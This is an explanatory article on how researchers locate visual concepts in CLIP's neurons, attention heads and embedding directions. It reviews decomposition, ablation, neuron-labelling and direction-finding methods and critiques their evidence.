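# How visual concepts are located in CLIP's neurons, attention heads and directions

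## What does it mean to locate a concept in CLIP?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns a picture into a vector and the other turns text into a vector. Both vectors lie in the same space, called the joint embedding space, where the vector for a photograph of a butterfly is close to the vector for the words "a photo of a butterfly". Researchers use CLIP to classify, search and segment images, and some image generators build on it.

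Any representation CLIP has of "butterfly", "blue" or "water background" was learned in training, without a supplied list of visual concepts, and is encoded somewhere in the model's few hundred million parameters. Researchers have looked for these concepts in single neurons, in attention heads and in directions in the model's vector spaces. To judge their findings, readers need to know how CLIP turns pixels into a vector and the different things "where" can mean.

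### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times slower than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words the caption contains. They then had the model predict only which caption, as a whole, belongs to which image, which made learning another four times as efficient.

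Training runs in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. The image encoder produces N vectors, the text encoder another N, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, whatever their lengths. The result is a grid of about a billion numbers, in which only the N on the diagonal belong to real pairs. The loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these 32,768 texts goes with this image?) and each column as the reverse question. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones.

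A trained CLIP model can classify photographs without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. One puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the resulting sentences, and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the image. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

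CLIP's text encoder turns a class name, or any other phrase, into a direction in the joint embedding space. Much of the work on CLIP's internals depends on this, because a vector from the middle of the image encoder can be labeled in English once it is projected into that space. These labels can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the text encoder can't distinguish them from the word "crane" alone. A method that names a component by its nearest phrase inherits that ambiguity. A text direction also shows only where a concept lies in CLIP's output, not which parts of the network moved the image there.

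### Two kinds of image encoder

Radford and colleagues trained five image encoders of one type, the ResNet, and three of another, the vision transformer.

In a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, "neuron" means a channel. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of the picture, producing a map of where the filter responds. The original ResNet averages the last maps over all positions. CLIP's version replaces this average with an attention pooling layer, which computes a weighted combination of positions, with weights that depend on the image. A CLIP ResNet therefore has attention heads only at the end, right after the last channels. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), which describes an automatic way of explaining these last channels, reports that CLIP-ResNet50 has 2,048 of them.

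Most of the later research deals with vision transformers, which have attention heads in every layer.

### One image through a vision transformer

One example is the 336 × 336 pixel version of ViT-L/14, the largest vision transformer in the original CLIP family. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which CLIP follows with small changes.

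The encoder first cuts the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch is 588 numbers (three colours per pixel), which a linear map turns into a vector of length 1,024. The encoder adds a position embedding to each vector to record where the patch came from. It also puts an extra vector in front, the class token, which starts with the same value for every picture, making 577 vectors, or tokens, in total.

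These pass through 24 layers. Each layer has two halves. The first is attention, with 16 heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over all 577 tokens, summing to 1, and uses them to average transformed copies of those tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the roles of two parts of a head. The attention weights determine which tokens information flows between, and the head's fixed value-output matrix determines what information moves. For example, a head might attend from the class token to a patch showing an apple, and its matrix might pick up the redness and drop the rest.

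The second half of the layer is an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 4,096 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to 1,024 numbers. The hidden units are the neurons of a vision transformer. ViT-L/14 has 98,304 neurons across its 24 layers, compared with 384 attention heads.

The attention and MLP halves of each layer both add their output to each token, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix that projects it into the joint embedding space. Since MLPs never mix tokens, any information about the image in the final embedding must have reached the class token through an attention head.

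### The embedding as a sum

Because layers only add, one can unroll the whole computation. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the embedding of an image I as

$$M(I)=P z^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,\mathrm{Attn}^{l}(I)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(I),$$

where $z^0$ is the class token at the start, $\mathrm{Attn}^l$ and $\mathrm{MLP}^l$ are what the two halves of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the final projection. The attention terms split further, into one vector for every layer $l$, head $h$ and token $i$:

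$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$, $W_{VO}$ is the head's value-output matrix, and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the previous layer's output for token $i$. For ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, this gives 221,568 vectors, all in the joint embedding space. The dot product of any of these vectors with the embedding of "a photo of a butterfly" measures how much that patch, through that head, moved the image's embedding toward the phrase's.

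Just before the projection, the model normalises the class token using the token's own mean and standard deviation, which is not a linear step. Gandelsman and colleagues record both values for each image, fold the scaling into $P$, and spread the leftover constant evenly over the terms. The terms then add up correctly, but none is fully independent of the rest because the scaling factor depends on the whole vector.

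### What a component contributes

A component's direct effect is the term it adds to this sum, which reaches the final embedding without passing through later layers. Researchers measure how much a direct effect matters with mean ablation. They replace the component's output with its average over a dataset, keep everything else fixed, and measure how much accuracy falls. The average is a better substitute than zero because a component may add the same constant to every image, and removing that constant shows little about what the component does with a particular image.

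Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effects of all MLPs at once in OpenCLIP models (open reproductions of CLIP), using averages over ImageNet's validation set. Accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% for ViT-L/14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% for the smaller ViT-B/16. The early attention layers were almost as dispensable. Accuracy collapsed only when the ablation included the last four attention layers.

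A neuron with little direct effect can still matter, because its output also feeds later layers, and the direct effect excludes that influence by definition. To measure the indirect effect, which includes it, one replaces the neuron's activation with its mean, runs the rest of the network, and compares the final embeddings. But a neuron that carries a concept may still look unimportant by this measure, because many other neurons carry the same concept and later layers can compensate for a missing one (called self-repair).

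Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, propose a quantity in between. The second-order effect of a neuron is what it adds to the final embedding by way of later attention heads. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$,

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

The first bracket depends on the image. It is the neuron's activation $p$ at token $i$, multiplied by how much a later head attends to that token. The second bracket depends only on the weights. It is the vector $w$ that the neuron adds to the residual stream whenever it fires, mapped through the head and into the joint space.

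The result depends heavily on which effect is ablated. In the ninth layer of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% after mean-ablating all neurons by the indirect method, but 29.6% after mean-ablating their second-order effects. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair, which is plausible, but the two ablations measure different things. The second-order ablation edits the sum after the network has finished, when no later layer can compensate. It therefore shows how much of the embedding arrived along second-order routes, but doesn't predict what would happen if the neurons were removed. It also omits some routes, including a neuron's influence on other neurons and on where later heads attend.

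### From component to concept, and back

These tools can be used to search from a concept to a component, or from a component to the concept it represents. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) does the latter for neurons. It records a neuron's activations on a set of probe images, uses CLIP to score the same images against a list of candidate phrases, and labels the neuron with the phrase whose scores follow its activations most closely. TextSpan, the corresponding algorithm for attention heads, picks the text descriptions that explain most of the variance in a head's output. Both methods can only choose from their list of candidates, so a component gets a label even if no phrase on the list describes what it tracks.

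The other search starts from the concept. For example, one can embed the word "butterfly" and rank all neurons by how strongly their effects point in the direction of that embedding or its opposite. This gives a set of neurons, often a large one. Gandelsman and colleagues use the top 200 for a single class name in one of their 2024 applications.

Succeeding in one search does not mean succeeding in the other. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that neuron 624 of a CLIP ResNet is most active on images of butterflies. This does not show whether CLIP's recognition of butterflies depends on this neuron alone or on many others as well. The latter is a reasonable guess, given the redundancy described above.

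Many units are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts or write several unrelated concepts into the embedding. One neuron in ViT-B/32 writes toward both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images include both boats and cars. This neuron doesn't represent a single concept, so a label that names only cars is incomplete. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. This is one motive for using sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Not every unit is polysemantic, though, and OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* describes high-level concepts inside CLIP, such as geographical regions and famous people.

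### Where in the network, and where in the picture

In computer vision, "localisation" usually means marking the pixels that an object occupies. The residual sum can also be used for this. Adding up the vectors $c_{i,l,h}$ over all layers and heads, separately for each patch, lets one score each patch against a given phrase, and the scores form a heatmap. Gandelsman and colleagues turned such heatmaps into outlines of objects and compared them with human annotations on 4,276 ImageNet pictures. They classified 75.21% of pixels correctly, against 70.27% for the best earlier method they compared.

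That is good evidence about pixels but little evidence about heads or neurons, because the heatmap adds all the heads together. Conversely, a head may respond to the season or the number of objects in a photograph, neither of which has an outline. A model can also detect a concept without locating it in the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies classifiers that score an image on a list of named concepts, then predict the class from those scores. This method relies on the assumption that a concept's score comes from the part of the image where the concept is, but a score for "water" could come from a duck instead.

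### Principal components

A single neuron may be the wrong unit of analysis if a concept is spread over many neurons and each of those neurons also responds to other concepts. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) gives this reason for analysing image classifiers by principal components, which are directions that can involve every neuron.

Take $n$ vectors of length $d$, for instance one activation vector per image. Subtract their mean $\mu$ from each and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $X$. The covariance matrix is

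$$C=\tfrac{1}{n}X^{\top}X,$$

and the variance of the data along a unit vector $v$ is $v^{\top}Cv$. The first principal component is the $v$ that makes this as large as possible. The second does the same among all directions orthogonal to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1. The total variance is 10, the first component accounts for 60% of it, and the first two together for 90%.

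The singular value decomposition gives the same directions without forming $C$. It writes $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by $n$. The squaring matters when reading published spectra. In the example, the singular values are in the ratio 2.45 to 1.73 to 1, and computing shares from them without squaring would wrongly credit the first component with 47%.

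To see how much the leading components carry, one can keep the top $k$ and discard the rest. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) gives the recipe for a matrix $A$ of raw activations:

$$A^{(k)}=(A-\mathbf{1}\mu^{\top})V_kV_k^{\top}+\mathbf{1}\mu^{\top}.$$

It subtracts the mean, projects onto the first $k$ components, and adds the mean back.

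Subtracting the mean (centring) can determine the result. Activations usually share a large common part, and *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) warns that without centring this part dominates any comparison between concepts. Suppose the mean in the example above has length 10. Without centring, its square, 100, is added to the 10 units of variance. The "first component" then accounts for more than 90% of the total and points almost exactly at the mean, so it describes what the images have in common and almost nothing about how they differ.

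Some papers skip centring. *Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) does not centre CLIP's text embeddings because it conjectures that a concept's embeddings lie on a thin spherical shell around the origin. This conjecture seems too weak to justify skipping the step, because it concerns only the vectors' lengths. Vectors of equal length can still cluster on one side of the sphere, with a mean far from zero.

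Principal components, even when computed correctly, are limited as a way to find concepts. They must be orthogonal, and there is no reason to expect the directions for "bird" and "beak" to be. They are also ranked by how much the data varies along them, so in a collection that mixes day and night photographs, the first component may correspond to brightness, regardless of which concept we are looking for.

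The phrase "the principal components of CLIP" has no definite meaning unless one specifies which vectors they were computed from. Researchers have computed principal components, or singular vectors, in five places in CLIP, so a 60% share in one place is not comparable with a 60% share in another.

- The activations for a concept chosen in advance. *Representation Engineering* (2023) does this in language models: it takes differences between the activations of paired inputs and keeps their first component as the concept's direction. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) does something similar with differences between prompts in CLIP's text embeddings.
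- The effects of one neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues collect a neuron's largest second-order effects, one vector per image, and let the first component stand for the neuron.
- The outputs of one attention head over many images. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) strengthens the components that help with a given task and weakens the others.
- The weights. Gentile and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition to a head's value-output matrix, which in ViT-L/14 yields 64 pairs of an input direction and an output direction. No images enter, so there is no mean to subtract and no variance to explain. A singular value here measures how strongly the head maps the one direction to the other.
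- The final embeddings. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) works on these and then rotates the axes to make them easier to interpret. Directions found at this stage describe CLIP's output, and it takes a further step to trace them to any head or neuron.

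## Can a neuron be understood from the images that excite it?

The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to look at the images that activate it most. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) did this for CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, two months after OpenAI announced the model. They studied RN50x4, a scaled-up CLIP ResNet in which a neuron is a channel, and used two tools. Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image by adjusting its pixels step by step, following the gradient of the neuron's activation, to make that activation as high as possible. Dataset examples are the images from a large existing collection that activate the neuron most.

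The best-known result is the "Spider-Man" neuron, which Goh and Michael Petrov noticed among the dataset examples. It responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character, whether in costume or drawn. OpenAI compares it to a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Such neurons are called multimodal because they respond to the same theme in photographs, drawings and writing. To show the different kinds of image that excite one neuron, Goh developed a variant of feature visualisation that makes one synthetic image for each facet, such as faces, logos, architecture or text.

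According to OpenAI, most neurons in RN50x4 were easy to interpret. They included families of neurons for emotions, animals, religious imagery and art styles, a few neurons that seem to count, and one for digitally altered images. Some associations were harmful. For example, a "Middle East" neuron was also associated with terrorism.

Written words can excite these neurons strongly enough to change CLIP's answer. Neuron 1330, the "finance" neuron, responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". Researchers used written dollar signs to make it fire, and CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting on a piece of paper is often enough for such a typographic attack. This is stronger evidence than a set of images that excite the neuron, because the researchers changed the input and CLIP's answer changed too. But it doesn't isolate the effect of neuron 1330, since written dollar signs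 also excite any other neuron or attention head that responds to text.

OpenAI warned that even a good list of neurons would leave out some concepts. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The concept also didn't divide neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP encodes it as a direction or a more complicated shape.

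Feature visualisation has also turned out to be a weaker tool than dataset examples. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw images that strongly excite part of a convolutional network, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Participants did well above chance after seeing synthetic images, and better after seeing natural ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects further criticisms, including Leavitt and Morcos's warning that people may wrongly assume a visualisation represents the neuron's behaviour. People may make the same assumption about dataset examples, and most of the automatic methods that followed depend on it.

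### CLIP as a labelling tool

Inspecting thousands of neurons by hand is slow. *CLIP-Dissect* automates the work, and can label all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. It uses CLIP to label the neurons of a network, which need not be CLIP itself. In the main experiments, it labels neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

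1. Take $N$ unlabelled images and $M$ candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common English ones. CLIP embeds them all, and the inner products $P_{i,j}=\langle I_i,T_j\rangle$ form the concept-activation matrix. Column $j$ records how well word $j$ fits each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each one. For a channel, average the activation map over all positions. This gives a vector $q_k$ with $N$ entries for neuron $k$.
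3. Compare $q_k$ with every column of the matrix, using some similarity function, and give the neuron the word with the highest score.

Here is an invented case with four images and two words.

| Image | Neuron's activation | CLIP score, "butterfly" | CLIP score, "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly on a flower | 9 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Butterfly on a wall | 8 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Field of flowers | 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
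| Car | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The cosine similarity between the activations and the "butterfly" column is 0.89, against 0.76 for "flower", so the neuron gets the label "butterfly". But a useless word that fits all four images equally would still score 0.74. CLIP's raw scores are all positive and lie close together, so cosine similarity barely separates good labels from bad ones, which is a problem when choosing among 20,000 candidates. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that cosine similarity performs poorly, and suggests that it gives too much weight to images that hardly excite the neuron.

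The best of the four similarity functions tested was SoftWPMI, a soft form of weighted pointwise mutual information. It scores a word $t$ by

$$\log\prod_{i}\big[1+p(x_i\in B_k)\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\big]-\lambda\log p(t).$$

$B_k$ is the set of images that excite neuron $k$ most, and $p(x_i\in B_k)$ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which image $x_i$ belongs to it. $p(t\mid x_i)$ is the probability of the word $t$ given that image, computed from CLIP's scores. An image fully inside the set contributes a factor of $p(t\mid x_i)$, while an image outside it contributes a factor of 1, so it has no influence. The last term penalises words that fit almost every image.

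Suppose the four images belong to the set to degrees 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the probabilities of "butterfly" are 0.6, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5, with the rest going to "flower". The product is then 0.52 for "butterfly" and 0.06 for "flower". The two words fit the whole collection about equally well, so the last term makes little difference, and "butterfly" scores much higher.

The choice of words matters as much as the formula. In the final layer of a classifier, the right label is known because each neuron scores one class. For ResNet-50, expanding the word list from 3,000 to 20,000 common words raised the average similarity between the label and the true class name, as measured by a separate sentence encoder, from 0.42 to 0.53. Using the ImageNet class names instead raised it to 0.97. Hidden neurons have no such list. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, *CLIP-Dissect* reports that 65.5% of its descriptions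 were a good match.

In an independent check, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) found fewer reliable labels. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, they trained a ResNet50V2, which is not a CLIP model, to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene. They labelled the 64 neurons of its dense layer in three ways, then searched Google Images for each label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images they tried activated the neuron.

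CLIP-Dissect's labels passed for 8 neurons, with only 5 distinct labels. The researchers' own method, a logical search through about two million categories derived from Wikipedia, produced labels that passed for 20 neurons, with 19 distinct labels. GPT-4's labels passed for 27 neurons, with 14 distinct labels, 12 of which passed a statistical test on held-out images.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the other two methods used ADE20K's object annotations, while CLIP-Dissect had only the images and a general word list. The criterion is also lenient, since a neuron that responded to everything would meet it with any label. Even so, new images did not confirm CLIP-Dissect's label for 56 of the 64 neurons, which is a good reason to treat such labels as hypotheses.

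### Descriptions written by language models

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, does not use a word list. They collected human descriptions of the images that most excite certain neurons and trained a captioning model to produce similar descriptions for other neurons. MILAN's descriptions are often too general. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* compares MILAN with GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, on the first 512 neurons of CLIP-ResNet50's last layer before the attention pooling. MILAN described 168 of them simply as "text". For many of these, GPT-4V gave the specific word that excites the neuron, or the subject the text comes from, such as video games.

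The procedure starts with the 100 images, out of a million from the web, that excite the neuron most. It keeps the 36 that lie closest together in CLIP's embedding space, shrinks them into a grid and prompts GPT-4V to describe what they have in common. To test the description, a second language model lists related concepts, and an image generator makes 50 pictures of the proposed concept and 50 of the related ones. The score is the share of pairs in which the picture of the proposed concept excites the neuron more, so 0.5 is chance. Neuron 11, described as "nfl team merchandise", scored 0.984 against alternatives such as tennis merchandise.

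That is a harder test than comparing the concept with random pictures. However, if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, keeping only 36 similar images can remove all the images of one of them before GPT-4V describes the set. The description could then pass the test easily while covering only half of what the neuron responds to.

The feature that a neuron's top images share may also not be the neuron's concept. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the method described the output neuron that scores tench, a freshwater fish, as "people holding fish". The network may use the people as a spurious cue, or photos of tench may just tend to show people holding them. We can't tell which from the images alone.

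*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) lets a small language model revise its guesses over ten rounds. In each round, the language model proposes a label, *LINE* generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is reported back to the language model. One neuron's label went from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The tests used ResNets, an ImageNet vision transformer and the vision model DINOv3, none of them CLIP. About 95% of the time, pictures of the final label excited the neuron more than control images did, compared with between 74% and 90% for CLIP-Dissect, depending on the vision model.

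### MICLIP and the objection to activation size

In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to treating a large activation as a sign that a concept is strongly present, because an activation can rise without the concept occurring, and a negative activation can push a model towards predicting that concept. They add that the top images describe only the input, which is a poor guide to what happened inside the model when it answered wrongly.

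Their alternative is to learn where each unit belongs in CLIP's joint embedding space. They train a linear map $E$, the neuron encoder, that takes a layer's activation vector $a$ into that space. For each of 100,000 ImageNet images, training pulls $E(a)$ towards CLIP's embedding of the image and towards the text embedding of the class that the model predicted, and pushes it away from the embeddings that belong to other images. Since $E$ is linear,

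$$E(a)=\sum_i a_i\,E(e^{(i)}),$$

where $e^{(i)}$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Each unit therefore has a fixed vector $E(e^{(i)})$ of its own, and its label is the concept whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that vector. In the transformers, these units are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP.

On the output neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-50, MICLIP named the right class every time. CLIP-Dissect got 95.6% right, but simply ranking neurons by their average activation got 99.4%. These results give little support to the objection, though output neurons are the easiest case for methods that rely on activation size, because their activations are the class scores.

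The test inside CLIP is more informative. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues picked five units in layer 10 of a ViT-B/16 and either doubled their activations or set them to zero. The model's normal accuracy was 61.12%. Doubling the units MICLIP chose raised accuracy by 1.10 percentage points, and zeroing them lowered it by 1.50. Doubling those CLIP-Dissect chose lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, and zeroing them lowered it by 1.16. Zeroing the units chosen by activation size lowered accuracy by far the most, 23.30 points, but doubling them also lowered it, by 8.05 points.

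Accuracy moved in the expected direction both times, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that MICLIP finds the right units. This seems fair as a criticism of the activation ranking. That ranking probably gets its results because it picks coordinates that are large for every image, so any change to them damages the model in general. But MICLIP's effects are small too, and its advantage over CLIP-Dissect when zeroing is about a third of a point. If removing five units lowers accuracy so little, most of what CLIP uses to recognise the class must be elsewhere or have a backup. The training also records only which activations go with which images and predictions, which is correlational, so the interventions are the only evidence about causes.

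### Selectivity on simple shapes

Photographs contain so many things at once that it is hard to tell which of them a neuron responds to. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, therefore made 500 synthetic images with one to five objects each, varying 5 shapes, 6 colours and 5 positions, which makes 16 features. They showed these to CLIP's ViT-L/14 and took the 30 images that most excited each unit. If $o_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs in those images, then

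$$a_i=\frac{o_i}{\sum_j o_j},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{16}a_i\log a_i.$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy. It is highest (2.77 with natural logarithms) when all 16 features occur equally often and lower when a few dominate, so the researchers looked for selective units among those with low entropy. They examined 24,576 units, 1,024 per layer. These are the outputs of the MLPs, not the hidden neurons inside them.

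Even the selective units mixed features. Unit 563 in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. The researchers see this as evidence of superposition and a possible reason why CLIP confuses a green square with a red square next to a green circle. Pairs of features that shared more selective units tended to lie closer together in CLIP's final embeddings, but the researchers call the correlation weak.

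Sorting units by low entropy tends to put those that respond to combinations of attributes ahead of those that respond to a single attribute. If every top image contains one object, a unit that responds to red would have an entropy of about 2.17, because its top images would still vary in shape and position. A unit that responds only to red circles would score about 1.64 and rank as more selective. Finding combinations at the top of the list is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The activation maps for unit 563 are better evidence, because they show it responding to circles and squares in separate images. A unit with high entropy may still have a function, because the feature it responds to most may not occur in pictures of coloured shapes.

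### How much of a neuron's work the strongest images show

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether a neuron can be understood from the images that excite it most. Their earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, uses a neuron's 100 strongest images by default, and MILAN uses 15. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they set one channel at a time to zero and measured how accuracy and loss changed on each validation image. They then calculated how much of the channel's total impact came from the images that excite it most.

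| Images included, strongest first | Average share of the total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 100 accounts for about 7.6 times as much of a channel's impact as an average image, so the strongest images are a sensible place to start. But there are so few of them that nearly all of the channel's impact falls on other images. The exact shares may be somewhat misleading because Oikarinen and Weng replaced activations with zero instead of the average. Any constant that a channel adds to every image therefore counts towards its impact. Mean ablation might give the strongest images a larger share, but that share would have to be far larger to justify looking at only 15.

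Images that activate a neuron less strongly can also show something different from its top images. Channel 136 in the network's last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dog-like animals. Anyone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow neuron. Oikarinen and Weng describe such a channel by a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all kinds of images. The sum for channel 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

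Zaigrajew and colleagues found similar results. Their labels separated pictures of the concept from control images very well. But when they compared a neuron's activations with how well each image fits the label, as scored by a model similar to CLIP, the average correlation was only between 0.03 and 0.08. A low correlation is partly to be expected, because most images contain nothing related to a narrow label and their small differences in activation are mostly noise. Still, knowing the label helps very little in predicting how the neuron responds to an ordinary image.

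None of these measurements were made on CLIP, but CLIP shows signs of the same problem. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Goh and colleagues, found that CLIP's neurons sometimes behave distinctly differently at medium and strong activations. He also found that negative values, which the network's activation function (ReLU) sets to zero, often have their own meaning. Even a complete account of these responses would describe only what excites a neuron. The neuron's second-order effect on the embedding has to be measured separately.

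## How is a direction found for a concept chosen in advance?

One can also start from a concept, such as "blue", and look for a direction $v$ that represents it. The dot product $v^{\top}h$ measures how strongly any vector $h$ from the same space expresses the concept. Four common ways to get $v$ are to embed a phrase, train a classifier, subtract averages, or take a principal component. These methods can give very different directions for the same concept.

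### From a phrase

In the joint embedding space, the text encoder $g$ already supplies a direction. The usual practice is to average its embeddings of the concept $c$ over $K$ templates $p_k$:

$$v_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g\big(p_k(c)\big).$$

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues extended this to vision models trained without text in *Text2Concept*. They used ImageNet's training images to fit a linear map $W$ that predicts CLIP's embedding of an image from another model's vector $h$ for the same image. A phrase with CLIP text embedding $t$ then has the direction $W^{\top}t$ in the other model, because $\langle t,Wh\rangle=\langle W^{\top}t,h\rangle$. The same method should give a phrase a direction in an earlier layer of CLIP, where one can't compare text embeddings with activations directly.

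Vision transformers trained without labels could sort images into 17 broad categories this way with 85% accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues also scored photographs from RIVAL10, a dataset with labelled attributes, on 28 attributes. The scores predicted the attributes with an AUROC of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier given only these 28 scores got the class right 93.8% of the time, against 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels. That is suspiciously close for such imperfect scores, which probably also contain other information about the class. The classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that each direction represents its phrase.

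Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, start from text directions and then adjust them. The columns of a matrix $A$ begin as the text embeddings of thousands of phrases, such as "has feathers". Multiplying an image's embedding by $A$ gives a list of concept scores, and the predicted class is the one whose name has the best-matching list. Training minimises

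$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}},$$

where the first term penalises moving away from the text embeddings and the second penalises predictions that differ from CLIP's.

On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, a CLIP ResNet-50 reached 70.6% accuracy on the classes used in training. With λ = 0.01, which keeps the directions close to their phrases, the concept scores gave only 37.7%. They gave 69.9% with λ = 1 and 70.7% with λ = 10, but at λ = 100 the explanations included concepts unrelated to the image. Accuracy was probably low at λ = 0.01 because thousands of phrases overlap, and whatever they have in common is counted many times when the scores are added up. The low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the individual text directions are wrong.

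### From labelled images

With images labelled $y_i=+1$ if they show the concept and $-1$ if they don't, one can train a linear probe on the activations $h_i$:

$$\min_{w,b}\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^{\top}h_i+b)}\big),\qquad v_{\text{probe}}=\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

Moayeri and colleagues credit Been Kim and colleagues with popularising such directions in 2018 under the name concept activation vectors. Kim's method then measures how sensitive the model's score for class $k$, $f_k(h)$, is to a change along the direction $v$. This sensitivity is $\nabla f_k(h)^{\top}v$. If it is positive for the class "zebra" and the concept "striped", a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The method works at any layer, but it requires collecting examples for every concept.

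The difference of means uses the same labels without training anything:

$$v_{\text{mean}}=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|}.$$

Some papers subtract the mean of all images, $\mu$, instead of the mean of the images without the concept, $\mu_-$. This changes only the length of the resulting vector, not its direction, because $\mu_+-\mu=(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $p$ is the share of images that show the concept.

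*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this to synthetic pictures in which each object covers a 4 × 4 block of visual tokens, and computes a separate direction for each of the 16 positions. As a control, it also measures projections onto colours and shapes that are not in the picture, because a rise in the "red" score might only reflect a rise in every concept's score.

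### From variance

The first principal component of the activations, the unit vector $v$ that maximises $v^{\top}Cv$ for their covariance matrix $C$, can be computed without labels. But the set must include images with and without the concept, or with different amounts of it. If every image shows something blue, blueness hardly varies, and the first component describes how the blue things differ from one another.

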